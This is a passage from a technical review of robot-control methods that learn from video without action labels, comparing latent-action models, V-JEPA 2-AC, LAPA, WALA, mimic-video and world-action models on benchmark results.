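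Labels for 2.5% of the video may not be enough for other collections. The score of 0.44 was less than half of what full labels achieved, and Nikulin and colleagues tuned their methods using the true actions, which a developer with unlabelled video does not have. More importantly, the labels came from the same figure as the video. When the video came mostly from three of the figures and the labels from the fourth, using the labels early still helped, but the policy was no better than one trained by imitation on the labelled recordings alone. A developer who combines videos of human hands with labels from a robot gripper also has video and labels from different bodies.

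Training with true actions also worked best on real robot video. In Xie and colleagues' tests on six datasets, with two kinds of code for each, it gave the lowest error in eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied in the other. These tests measured only how far the gripper moved. Turning the wrist and closing the fingers change few pixels, and Xie and colleagues found such movements hard to recover from video. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on Bridge V2, no model, not even the one trained with action labels, predicted these movements better than guessing the average.

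### Next-state models without latent actions

These findings concern latent action models and apply to other next-state models only by analogy. Emu3.5, for instance, predicts the next picture from earlier pictures and text. It has no inverse model that receives the future frame, so future leakage in Lee and colleagues' sense cannot occur. The variance problem has a counterpart, because an objective that counts every part of the picture also rewards a model for predicting the curtain, and a model with limited capacity may then predict the gripper less well. But its features can still contain the gripper's position, and a decoder trained later on labelled data may be able to recover it. The theorems about $z$ do not establish how much is lost, which depends on the model and the data.

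*Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier paper, comes closer to such models because it covers learning from video more generally, including models that predict later frames. It proves that some video-based methods succeed when there is no exogenous noise, and that with such noise, learning from video can take exponentially more data than learning from action-labelled recordings. This is a worst-case result and may not apply to ordinary kitchen videos. But as the researchers added noise in their experiments, frame prediction deteriorated faster than a method that used action labels.

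Later work avoids the worst case, still without action labels. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) gives an algorithm that provably learns from a reasonable amount of video if the recordings come from two agents that behave differently. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) uses a similar idea to establish when latent actions can be recovered in principle. If one person usually lifts the cup and another usually slides it, the cup's movements will differ between their videos, while the curtain's will not. Any systematic difference must then come from the actions. The method requires knowing which demonstrator made each recording, and it assumes that demonstrators differ only in what they do. Internet videos often violate this assumption, since different people usually film in different kitchens.

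## How systems trained on video were made to control robots

Developers have turned video-trained models into robot controllers in at least three ways. Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts the results of many possible movements and picks the movement whose predicted result is closest to a goal. LAPA learns latent actions from video, then learns real commands from a small set of demonstrations. mimic-video adds an action decoder to a video generator and trains it on the generator's internal features. All three needed action labels before they could move a robot, but they differ in how many labels they used and which part of the system learned from them.

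### Planning towards a picture

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained the base of *V-JEPA 2*, an encoder with about a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of video, most of it from YouTube. They hid patches of each clip and had a small predictor network predict the features of the hidden patches from the visible ones. The correct answers came from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the first. Using this copy helps keep the encoder from producing the same features for every input. This stage involved no robot actions, and the resulting model has no input for them.

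Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on recordings of a Franka robot arm from the DROID dataset. They used just under 62 hours, or about one hour of robot data for every 16,000 hours of video. The encoder turns each frame $o_t$ into features $e_t$, a list of about 360,000 numbers. DROID also records the state of the gripper, $r_t$, as seven numbers: three for its position, three for its orientation and one for its fingers. The change in these numbers between two frames, a quarter of a second apart, serves as the action:

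$$a_t = r_{t+1} - r_t.$$

Training adjusts the new predictor $P$ to minimize

$$\lVert P(e_t, r_t, a_t) - e_{t+1} \rVert_1,$$

the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted features and the real ones. ($P$ also receives the earlier frames and actions of the clip, which the formula leaves out.) Errors build up when a model predicts from its own predictions, so a second term in the objective feeds the predictor's output back in and scores the result two steps ahead. The finished system, V-JEPA 2-AC, is a forward dynamics model that predicts features instead of pixels.

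To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the finished result. The encoder turns the picture into features $e_{\text{goal}}$, and the planner looks for the action $a$ that minimizes

$$\lVert P(e_t, r_t, a) - e_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1.$$

It searches for an action using the cross-entropy method. It draws 800 random actions from a bell curve, predicts the outcome of each, and keeps the 10 whose outcomes are closest to the goal. Then it fits a new bell curve to those 10 and draws another 800 from that. After ten rounds, the robot carries out the average of the final curve, takes a new picture and starts again.

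The predictions can be fairly rough because the robot replans after every move. In one test, the correct move was 10 centimetres, but the predicted distance to the goal was lowest for a move of about 5 centimetres in the same direction. A robot making that move would stop short, then get closer after replanning. In the reaching tests that Assran and colleagues plotted, the gripper always ended up within 4 centimetres of its target.

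V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions also seem to depend on the action, which Wang and colleagues want evaluators to check, though the evidence is a single illustration and not a measurement. Assran and colleagues trained a network to turn predicted features back into pictures, then compared the same arm movement with the gripper closed and with it open. The predicted cup moved with the arm when the gripper was closed and stayed in place when it was open.

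The planner looks only one action ahead, so it struggles with tasks that have several parts. Suppose the goal picture shows the cup at the far end of the table with the gripper beside it. Moving the empty gripper straight there would make the scene look more like the picture, so nothing leads the planner to fetch the cup first. Assran and colleagues therefore divided pick-and-place tasks into parts themselves, supplying three pictures that showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. V-JEPA 2-AC only had to find the movements, working towards the first picture for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4.

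A model like Emu3.5, which generates pictures of completed subtasks, might be able to supply the sub-goals if it drew the real arm in its real position.

### What "unlabeled" meant

Assran and colleagues describe the 62 hours as "unlabeled robot videos", meaning that V-JEPA 2-AC's training data didn't include each recording's task, success or reward. The data did include action labels in the usual sense, which they computed from gripper states recorded while people teleoperated a robot. Only V-JEPA 2's encoder learned without action labels.

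Doing without the other labels still saves work, because nobody has to sort or describe the recordings. Failed attempts are as useful as successful ones, since a forward model can also learn from a dropped cup. The roughly 23,000 recordings that Assran and colleagues used included both. But the word "unlabeled" can easily mislead readers, because the recordings did include the robot's movements.

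### How well the planner worked

Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID. They collected no training data there, though the system's training recordings did include the same type of arm. The main competitor was Octo, a 2024 VLA pretrained on more than a million robot trajectories. Assran and colleagues fine-tuned Octo on all of DROID and gave it goal pictures too. Each figure below averages ten trials in each laboratory, with varied object locations and starting positions.

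| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick and place a box | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2-AC did much better than Octo on most tasks that involved an object, using far less robot data. The exception was moving while holding a box, where they differed by one trial in twenty. V-JEPA 2-AC scored higher on pick-and-place than on grasping alone, even though pick-and-place includes a grasp. This must be due to either chance or some difference between the set-ups.

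*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a retest of V-JEPA 2-AC on 27 combinations of starting position and goal, with five attempts at each. All five attempts at each combination had the same outcome, so the success rate depends mainly on which combinations the testers choose. Ten trials with varied positions cover only ten of a great many possible set-ups, and repeating those ten would reveal little more.

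Assran and colleagues also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Cosmos, which originally took no action input, on DROID with actions, and ran the same kind of search on the same graphics card. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each action with 80 candidates per round. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800, evaluating about 150 times as many candidates per second. Planning the 18 steps of a pick-and-place task would take about 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos.

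In the one laboratory where both ran, Cosmos failed all 20 pick-and-place trials, while V-JEPA 2-AC completed 8 of 10 with the cup and 5 of 10 with the box. Assran and colleagues report that their model did better on every skill, but the two tied at 2 out of 10 on grasping the box. The comparison is good evidence that planning takes much less computation when a model predicts features, but weaker evidence that Cosmos's predictions were worse, since its search was ten times smaller. V-JEPA 2-AC still needed 16 seconds to plan each movement, which is too slow to catch a cup that has started to tip.

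The other main weakness was sensitivity to the camera's position. An action such as "5 centimetres to the left" is defined relative to the robot's base, which is often out of the picture, so V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer which way the robot's axes point. When Assran and colleagues moved the camera around the table, the inferred axes rotated almost in proportion to its position. They had tried several positions by hand before settling on one that worked. Training on the views from DROID's right-hand cameras as well as its left-hand ones lowered performance when the predictor did not know where the camera stood. They suggest a correction that they did not use in the tests, in which the robot makes some random movements, compares them with the ones the model infers, and corrects for the rotation. This would require no demonstrations, though it would use records of the robot's own actions.

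Later work has tried to do without the extra pictures. In *RoboJEPA* (2026), the planner receives only the final image, including for pick-and-place. The paper compares it with two VLAs, π0-FAST and π0.5, which receive a written instruction instead. A picture of the goal contains more information than a sentence, such as exactly where the cup should stand, so a higher score for the planner would not by itself show that planning is the better method.

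### Latent actions in LAPA

LAPA does not search for actions when the robot runs. It is a VLA that outputs commands directly, and latent actions play a part only in its training. Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, divided the training into three stages:

1. An inverse model and a forward model learn a code for the change between two frames, as in the previous section. In most of the experiments, a code consists of four symbols from a vocabulary of eight, which allows 4,096 different codes. The second frame comes 0.6 seconds after the first in robot video and 2.4 seconds after it in human video.
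2. The inverse model assigns a code to every frame. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters then learns to predict the code from the current frame and a written instruction.
3. The researchers replace the output layer that predicted codes with a new one for robot commands, and fine-tune the model on a small set of action-labelled demonstrations. Only the part that processes images stays frozen.

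Unlike LAPO's policy, LAPA's finished robot policy never translates codes into commands. Ye and colleagues also tried a decoder like LAPO's, but a fresh output layer worked better. Training LAPA to predict codes affects the finished policy only by setting the network weights from which the third stage starts.

Ye and colleagues ran their most informative comparison in Language Table, a simulation in which an arm pushes blocks around a flat surface. They pretrained LAPA on 181,000 simulated recordings without the actions, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 with actions. As a benchmark, they pretrained a second copy of the same model on the true actions. They pretrained a third on actions guessed by an ordinary inverse dynamics model, which had been trained on the 1,000 labelled recordings. In a harder version, the pretraining recordings came from a real robot, while the fine-tuning and tests were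 still simulated. Each model made 250 attempts in each version.

| Pretraining recordings | No pretraining | Guessed actions | LAPA | True actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 181,000 from the simulator | 15.6% | 44.0% | 62.0% | 77.0% |
| 440,000 from a real robot | 15.6% | 18.0% | 33.6% | 64.8% |

In the first version, LAPA achieved about three-quarters of the improvement from true labels. When the pretraining video came from the real robot, it achieved a little over a third. Even that result overstates how well LAPA did on most tasks, because it depends heavily on one of the five kinds, separating blocks, in which LAPA and the model with true labels both reached 84%. In the other four, LAPA averaged 21% and the model with true labels averaged 60%.

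The advantage of latent actions over guessed ones also depended on how many labels were available. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned on 7,000 labelled recordings of the separating task and tested the models on all five kinds of task. LAPA reached 73.2% and the model with guessed actions 72.0%. With unfamiliar objects, the model with guessed actions did better, reaching 60.8% against LAPA's 54.8%. A developer who has enough labels to train a good inverse dynamics model may gain little from latent actions, at least when the labels and the video come from the same environment.

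Ye and colleagues tested LAPA and OpenVLA on a real Franka arm, which had to knock over an object, cover one with a towel, and put one in a sink. They fine-tuned each model on 150 demonstrations per task and ran 54 trials per model, with partial credit for steps such as reaching the right object. LAPA, pretrained on the large Open X-Embodiment collection without its action labels, scored 50.1%. OpenVLA, a leading VLA at the time, was pretrained on the same collection with the labels and scored 43.9%. Compared trial by trial, LAPA did better in 17, OpenVLA did better in 9, and they tied in 28. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in six. The models also started from different networks, so the result shows that pretraining without action labels could compete with pretraining with them, but not that it was better.

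Ye and colleagues also pretrained LAPA only on 220,000 short videos of people handling everyday objects. This is closer to learning from internet video, since the recordings showed no robots. LAPA then scored 34.0%, against 21.2% with no pretraining. Pretraining on robot video gave a higher score, 50.1%, but the robot collection was more than four times as large and contained far more examples of picking up and placing things.

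LAPA's main weakness was grasping. In the sink task, it reached the right object more often than OpenVLA (83% of the time versus 67%), but it often closed the gripper too early and scored lower overall. Ye and colleagues think 150 demonstrations were too few, because each contains only one or two grasps. The codes may also contribute to the problem, since closing the fingers changes few pixels. In the human videos, some codes recorded camera movement, an example of the background problem described in the previous section.

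### What later latent-action methods changed

Later methods have surpassed LAPA, which now serves as a baseline. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) lists average success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, of 65.7% for LAPA, 95.2% for the latent-action UniVLA and 97.2% for VLA-JEPA. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA trained on robot actions, reaches 97.1%, so the best latent-action methods have caught up with conventional ones on this benchmark. The developers changed much else besides the latent actions, including the underlying networks, and the scores do not measure each change's contribution.

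One change was to stop predicting pixels. UniVLA predicts features from an image encoder, with a written instruction as an extra input. *WALA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) predicts only how features and distances from the camera change between the current frame and four later ones, so that the code would describe movement and not scenery. Other methods add information from the robot. villa-X also predicts the robot's state, and LAOM uses some action labels while it learns the codes.

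Another change was to combine the later stages. LAPA learns from unlabelled video first, then from labelled demonstrations without returning to the video. WALA's policy trains on both at once. For every clip, it learns to match the latent action that the pretrained encoder computed and to predict the visual change that followed. If the clip has action labels, it also learns to output the correct commands. The policy computes the commands from its latent actions alone, so both kinds of training shape the same representation.

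Liu and colleagues used RoboCasa-GR1-Tabletop, a set of 24 simulated humanoid tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each, to test how much this reduces the need for action labels. With 10% of the demonstrations, WALA succeeded 53.9% of the time. The same network trained on actions alone succeeded 18.1% of the time with that amount of data and 54.2% with all the demonstrations. Adding the remaining recordings without their actions raised WALA's success rate by up to 13.9 percentage points. With all the labels, it reached 75.2%.

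Only part of this 21-point advantage came from pretraining. A version that learned to predict visual changes during policy training, with no latent action model pretrained beforehand, already reached 67.8%. The pretrained latent action model accounted for the remaining 7.4 points. (On RoboTwin, an easier benchmark, the best version of WALA scored 92.3%, hardly more than the 91.8% of Fast-WAM, a world-action model.)

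Human video helped on a real robot too. With 50 robot demonstrations of each of four tasks, WALA succeeded in 63.3% of trials. Adding 400 human videos per task raised this to 74.2%, about the same as the 75.0% it reached with 200 robot demonstrations and no human videos. In another experiment, the policy received no robot demonstrations of three new tasks, such as opening a wooden cabinet. It succeeded in 13 of 90 trials without human videos of those tasks and in 47 of 90 with 150 videos of each.

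This is the best evidence here that video without action labels can teach a robot a new task. But the policy had already learned commands from robot demonstrations of other tasks, and Liu and colleagues think the human videos helped it reuse those movements rather than learn new ones. The videos also showed people doing the same tasks the robot was meant to learn, which makes them much more useful to it than typical YouTube videos.

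### An action decoder on a video generator

mimic-video leaves the prediction of the future to an existing video generator and trains a smaller network to turn its features into commands. Pai, Achenbach and colleagues (2025), in *mimic-video*, used Cosmos-Predict2, a generator with 2 billion parameters from NVIDIA. They first adapted it to video of the robots they wanted to control, without actions. Then they froze it and trained the action decoder from scratch on labelled demonstrations.

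Cosmos-Predict2 produces video by removing noise. If $v$ is a real video in compressed form and $\varepsilon$ is random noise, training mixes the two,

$$v^{\tau} = (1 - \tau)\, v + \tau\, \varepsilon,$$

and the network learns which direction leads from the mixture back to the video. At $\tau = 1$ there is only noise, and at $\tau = 0$ only video. To generate a clip, the network starts from pure noise and moves towards $\tau = 0$ in many small steps. This would take too long to repeat every time the robot needed new commands.

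Pai and colleagues found that they could control a robot without generating the finished video. Their system gives the network the last five camera frames, the instruction and pure noise in place of future frames. It runs the network once, up to the 19th layer, and passes that layer's features to the action decoder. The noise contains no information about what will happen, so anything the features contain about the future comes from the frames and the instruction. The decoder also receives the robot's joint or gripper positions, and it outputs a short sequence of commands. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' method, the system does not need to track a gripper through a generated video.

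More surprisingly, features from a partly denoised video often worked better than those from a finished one. On SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks modelled on a real robot, average success was highest when the video was still pure noise. Pai and colleagues offer two explanations. The decoder was trained on features of real video, which lacks the small errors found in generated video, and noise may hide those errors. Also, when a video is nearly finished, the network has little left to change, so its internal features may contain less information about how the scene is moving.

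To distinguish between the two explanations, they gave the decoder real future video, which has no generation errors, with different amounts of noise. The decoder was most accurate at about $\tau = 0.4$ and became much worse as the noise disappeared, which supports the second explanation. The first may still contribute, since the best setting for generated video was noisier than 0.4.

Pai and colleagues also tested how much of the difficulty lies in predicting the future. They replaced the features of the predicted video with features of the true future frames, taken from an expert's successful run. The robot then succeeded almost every time, even when the video generator had not been adapted to robot video. With predicted frames, it succeeded less often, and adapting the generator helped. They conclude that control depends largely on predicting the right video.

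The experiment shows that a small decoder can recover the commands from the features. The conclusion goes somewhat further than this. The true frames show a whole successful run, so they also reveal what the robot should do, including where to grasp and when to let go. A better video generator would help only if it made those choices correctly. The decoder had learned from action labels, so the result does not suggest that good video prediction could replace those labels.

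### The tenfold saving

Pai and colleagues report that mimic-video needs a tenth as much data as a VLA. They tested this on three parts of LIBERO, which provide 50 demonstrations per task. For comparison, they built a VLA in the style of π0.5, with a backbone pretrained on images and text and the same kind of action decoder as mimic-video. With five demonstrations per task, or 10% of the data, mimic-video's decoder matched the best success rate that the VLA's decoder reached with any amount of data. With one demonstration per task, it succeeded 77% of the time. With all the data, mimic-video averaged 93.9% and the VLA 85.9%.

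The test was fair to both backbones, and if anything it favoured the VLA, whose backbone had also trained on the tasks' actions. But the tenfold saving covers only the demonstrations used to train the action decoder. The video backbone had separately learned from robot video, so the method needs fewer action labels but may not reduce the need for robot recordings as much. The comparison VLA also lacked the large-scale robot pretraining of the real π0.5. A VLA pretrained on thousands of hours of robot actions may need fewer new demonstrations, and one system in the comparison with such pretraining reached 96.9%, ahead of mimic-video.

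Mimic-video also beat the comparison VLA on SIMPLER, scoring 46.9% against 35.4%. Pai and colleagues raised the score to 56.3% by choosing the best noise level for each task. They chose those levels on the benchmark's own tasks, so 46.9% is the better estimate of what a user could expect.

mimic-video also controlled a pair of real arms with humanoid hands. One action decoder learned to sort packages from 512 demonstrations (about an hour and a half in total), and another learned to stow a measuring tape from 480 (about two and a quarter hours). Using one camera, mimic-video succeeded 93.0% of the time at sorting packages and 72.0% at stowing the tape. A policy trained on each task alone, without a video generator, reached 74.1% and 42.6% with additional cameras on the wrists. Some of mimic-video's lead may come from training on more video of these robots, since its video backbone was first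 adapted to a wider collection of 200 hours of robot video.

### Where action data enters

*From Video to Control* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern across the field, with models learning prediction from video and control from a smaller amount of robot data. It counts video as free of action annotation even when the recordings include robot actions, as long as the training does not use them. A developer can therefore train an "action-free" base on robot recordings by withholding the commands, as LAPA's developers did.

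The systems also differ in what an operator can check before the robot moves. V-JEPA 2-AC can show the predicted result of a movement if someone trains a network to turn its features into pictures. mimic-video can finish generating its video with extra computation, but its commands come from the unfinished features and may not match the finished video. LAPA's final policy outputs only commands. Zheng and colleagues consider this a general drawback of policies that go directly from video features to actions, because a fault in the connection between them is hard to find.

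BAAI says Orca's base learned without action labels, which would also be true of the base of every system in the table below. A system can fit that description whether it uses 62 hours of labelled robot data or an hour and a half per task, and whether a later stage of training changes most of the network or none of it.

| System | What learned without action labels | What learned from action labels | Labelled data |
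|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | The video encoder, then frozen | A forward model that predicts features, used for planning | Under 62 hours from DROID |
| LAPA | The latent codes, and a policy that predicts them | The same policy with a new output layer; only its image-processing part stays frozen | 1,000 or 7,000 simulated recordings; 150 real demonstrations per task |
| WALA | The latent action model | The policy, which trains on labelled and unlabelled clips together | 50 or 200 real demonstrations per task in the main robot tests |
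| mimic-video | The video generator, including its adaptation to robot video, then frozen | A separate action decoder | 1 to 50 simulated demonstrations per task on LIBERO; about 1.5 to 2.25 hours per task on real robots |

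## Controlled experiments on whether predicting the future improves control

It is hard to say why two finished robot systems score differently, because they usually differ in network, data and training all at once. In 2026, several groups tried to separate these causes by changing a single part of one world-action model (WAM). They wanted to know whether learning to predict video as well as commands improves a policy, and whether the policy needs those predictions while the robot is running or only during training.

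### Predicting video during training

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, joined Wan2.2, a video generator with 5 billion parameters, to an action network with 1 billion. Both networks work by removing noise, like the generator in mimic-video. The video network learns to recover the future frames of a clip, the action network learns to recover the 32 commands that go with them, and training minimizes a weighted sum of the two errors:

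$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{video}}.$$

The action network can use the video network's features of the current frame but not those of future frames. The robot therefore doesn't need future frames after training, and the video network runs once for each batch of commands, on only the current frame.

Yuan and colleagues compared this design with three variants. The first removes noise from the video and the commands together, and the action network takes the future frames as input while they are being generated. The second generates the video first and then infers the commands from it. The third drops the video error from training. They tested all four designs on LIBERO and on RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two robot arms.

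| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM (predicts video only in training) | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Generates video and commands together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Generates video first, then commands | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video prediction in training | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Leaving video prediction out of training lowered scores by 8 percentage points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO. Generating future video at test time changed scores by only about a point, lowering them on one benchmark and raising them on the other. The version that generates video first had a delay of 810 milliseconds per batch, against 190 for Fast-WAM. On a real robot folding towels, the version trained without video prediction succeeded only 10% of the time, despite 60 hours of demonstrations. Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction may help mainly by improving what the network learns in training.

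The 8 points measure what a policy gains by predicting the video in its own demonstrations, which evidently contain useful information that training on the commands alone leaves unused. The experiment does not measure the value of action-free video, because every clip had action labels. All four versions also started from Wan2.2's weights, so even the last one benefited from Wan2.2's earlier training on general video.

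There is also reason for caution about the near tie between the other three versions. Half of the RoboTwin tests used heavily randomized scenes, but so did 25,000 of the 27,500 training demonstrations, so the policies had already seen this kind of randomization. The versions also differed much more on some individual tasks than on average. In unrandomized scenes, Fast-WAM opened a microwave in 62% of trials, while the joint version, which generates video and commands together, opened it in 3%. Without that task and two others (pressing a stapler and putting a can in a basket), the joint version would have been ahead of Fast-WAM by a little over a point.

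### Taking the future away in unfamiliar conditions

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, repeated the comparison in September under harder conditions. They kept Fast-WAM's networks and training settings and changed only whether the action network could read the video network's features of future frames. They first tested both versions on ordinary LIBERO tasks. Then they varied conditions such as the camera angle, the lighting or the wording of the instruction, reduced the number of demonstrations, or set tasks for which the policies had no action labels.

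| Test | With access to the future | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Changed scenes | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| 10 demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50 | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| New tasks, no data | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| New tasks, with action-free video of them | 69.90% | 5.90% |

In familiar conditions (the first row), the two versions are less than a point apart, which is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' findings. The gap grows to 14 points in changed scenes and 64 on new tasks with video. A developer who tested only in familiar conditions would have concluded that the robot doesn't need to predict the future.

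The pattern also held on a real two-armed robot, where Zhou and colleagues gave partial credit for completed steps. In familiar conditions, the version with access scored 87.0% and the version without it scored 87.6%. When they changed the lighting, the background or the positions of the objects, the version with access scored 68.3% and the version without it scored 25.2%.

### Learning a new task from video alone

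The last row of the table bears most directly on action-free training, because it shows the effect of adding only video without action labels. LIBERO's 40 tasks come in four groups of ten. Zhou and colleagues trained a policy with action labels on three groups and tested it on the fourth, then averaged the results after each group had served as the test. They repeated the experiment, but also trained the video network on recordings of the test group without action labels. The added video raised success by almost 64 points when the action network could read the predicted future, and by less than 4 when it could not.

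The chain rule from the beginning of this report suggests why. Video of the new task can teach the policy how the scene should change. Labelled demonstrations of other tasks can teach it which command produces each change, if a movement calls for the same command whatever the task is. Suppose a policy has labelled demonstrations of putting cups on shelves, plus unlabelled video of cups going into drawers. When the instruction is to use the drawer, the video network predicts a cup moving towards the drawer, and the action network has already learned the commands for moving a cup in a given direction. If the action network doesn't receive that prediction, it has only the features of the current frame, where the cup is still on the table, even though the video network may have learned exactly what should happen next.

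The same action-free video can improve control a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how the action network connects to the model that learned from the video. BAAI says Orca's base was trained without action labels, but this doesn't establish whether the part that issues commands can use the base's predictions about the next state.

The test was favourable to action-free video in some respects. The policy had learned from labelled demonstrations of thirty other tasks, and LIBERO's recordings all show the same simulated arm, so neither the body nor the camera set-up changed between the labels and the video. The experiment shows that video can extend an existing controller to new tasks. It does not show that a robot could learn to move without any labels, or that videos of human hands would have worked as well. (In the WALA experiments described earlier, human videos of new tasks also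 helped, but by less.)

The gain also varied with the task. With access and video, the policy succeeded about 95% of the time on tasks with new spatial arrangements or new objects, 58% on tasks with new goals, and 32% on long tasks. On ten RoboTwin tasks that Zhou and colleagues withheld, video raised success from 5.4% to 47.3% with access and from 3.5% to 4.8% without access. When a real robot had to store objects in a given order, a new task, video raised the score from 3.3% to 68.9% with access and from 0% to 10.0% without access.

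Access to future frames does not always improve control much, however. LingBot-VA, another WAM that generates future frames, went from 15.2% to 71.1% on LIBERO when it received video of the new tasks, but only from 0% to 1.1% on RoboTwin. It also scored only 3.9% on RoboTwin with ten labelled demonstrations per task, so its difficulty there may have little to do with video.

### How much of the future is necessary

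Generating video is slow, so Zhou and colleagues looked for the point at which it stops helping. The full process takes ten passes through the video network, each removing some noise from the future frames. They took the trained version with access, stopped the video network early, and let the action network continue with the features it had by then. On LIBERO's spatial tasks, a single pass beat no access by 26 points in changed scenes and by 90 points on new tasks with video. The other nine passes did not add as much as 2 points in any of the four settings they tried.

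On the first pass, the future frames are still pure noise, as they were when mimic-video did best in simulation. To denoise them, the video network has to start computing where the arm and the cup will go, and the action network reads the features from that computation.

The slots have to contain the kind of noise used in the video network's original training. When Zhou and colleagues filled them with zeros, success on new spatial tasks with video fell from 97.2% to 9.8%. With specially trained placeholders, success was 10.6%.

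Simple-WAM, a new system based on these findings, runs the video network once on pure noise. Half of its video training also uses pure noise, to give the network more practice at the one step the robot will use. Simple-WAM reached 79.5% in changed scenes and 73.6% on new LIBERO tasks with video, better than the version that generates the whole future. It needed 75 milliseconds per batch of commands, compared with 287 for full generation and 62 for no access at all. On RoboTwin's new tasks it reached 44.5%, slightly behind full generation.

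### A wider gap on varied robot data

Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, tested whether generating the future improves control, using DROID, a dataset recorded in hundreds of scenes. They compared Fast-WAM's design with a policy that generates the future and then infers commands from it. Both used the same video generator and the same size of action network. The test environments were absent from the training data. In simulation, the policy that generated the future succeeded in 96.7% of 120 trials and Fast-WAM in 9.2%. On real robots, the policy that generated the future succeeded in 80.0% of 60 trials and Fast-WAM in 13.3%.

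The real-robot scores slightly understate Fast-WAM's performance. One task was to put three blocks in a bowl, and Fast-WAM placed at least one block in 80% of the trials but never all three, so every trial counted as a complete failure. Even so, the other policy placed all three in 85% of its trials.

The two policies differed in more than their access to the future. Kapoor and colleagues trained Fast-WAM's video and action networks together, but they trained the other policy's video network first and then froze it. This difference does not explain Fast-WAM's low score, because Fast-WAM succeeded in only 1.7% of the simulated trials when it used the same frozen video network. The policy that generated the future also used guidance, a technique that makes a video follow its instruction more closely, and Fast-WAM has no equivalent setting at test time. Guidance may account for part of the gap,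 since Fast-WAM often picked up objects that the instruction had not mentioned.

Freezing the video network had the opposite effect on LIBERO-PRO, a variant of LIBERO with altered objects, positions and instructions. It raised Fast-WAM's average from 44.5% to 51.3% and that of the policy that generated the future from 51.6% to 54.4%, so the gap shrank from 7 points to 3. Kapoor and colleagues think that training on LIBERO's narrow set of actions damages what the video network learned earlier, and that the damage is worse when the action network receives no generated future. Zhou and colleagues trained both networks together throughout, so their 14-point gap in changed scenes might also have been smaller with a frozen video network. Such damage seems less likely to explain the 64-point gap on new tasks.

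### When one pass through the video network fails

Kapoor and colleagues also tried running a single pass over random noise and feeding the resulting features to the action network, much as Simple-WAM does. On LIBERO-PRO this worked as well as generating the whole future, but on DROID it succeeded less than 3% of the time in simulation.

They give a mathematical reason. Let $v$ be the future video, $o$ the current frame and $g$ the instruction. A network of this type learns to minimize squared error, and pure noise contains no information about which future will occur. The best estimate of the video that it can make in one step is therefore

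$$\hat{v} = \mathbb{E}[v \mid o, g],$$

the average of all the futures that might follow. This is the averaging problem of action-free prediction in another form. If half of the demonstrators hold a cup by its handle and half by its rim, the average shows a blurred gripper somewhere between the two, and a robot that followed it might not hold the cup at all. When everybody does the task in the same way, the average is a perfectly good prediction. Kapoor and colleagues measured how far videos generated from random noise differed from the recorded ones, and the squared error was more than ten times larger on DROID than on LIBERO.

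Generating a complete video from random noise during training did not solve the problem either. The generated video might show a grasp by the handle while the recorded commands are for a grasp by the rim, so the action network would learn from a mismatched pair. Their system, iWAM, addresses both difficulties. The video network learns to turn noise into a finished video in one step, and also to recover the noise that would have produced a given video. During training, the action network receives features computed from the noise that belongs to the recorded video, so the features and the commands describe the same grasp. At test time, iWAM draws random noise, which in effect picks one of the possible futures, and passes it through the video network once.

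iWAM succeeded 93.3% of the time in the DROID simulation. A faster variant succeeded in 85.0% of the real-robot trials, and took about a sixth as long to choose its commands as the policy that generates the future. On real robots it did slightly better than that policy, but the difference was only 3 trials in 60.

These results limit Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that pure noise is sufficient, which held on LIBERO, RoboTwin and a few real tasks with 200 demonstrations each. The two experiments are not an exact match, since Simple-WAM trains its networks together and Kapoor and colleagues froze theirs. But one ordinary pass may not be enough for a developer with varied data, which would include most internet video.

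### Do vision-language-action models generalize better?

*OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared many systems on eight simulated benchmarks and found that WAMs do better in conditions that resemble their training data, while vision-language-action models (VLAs) generalize better. This conflicts with an argument researchers often make for WAMs, that predicting video helps a robot cope with unfamiliar conditions.

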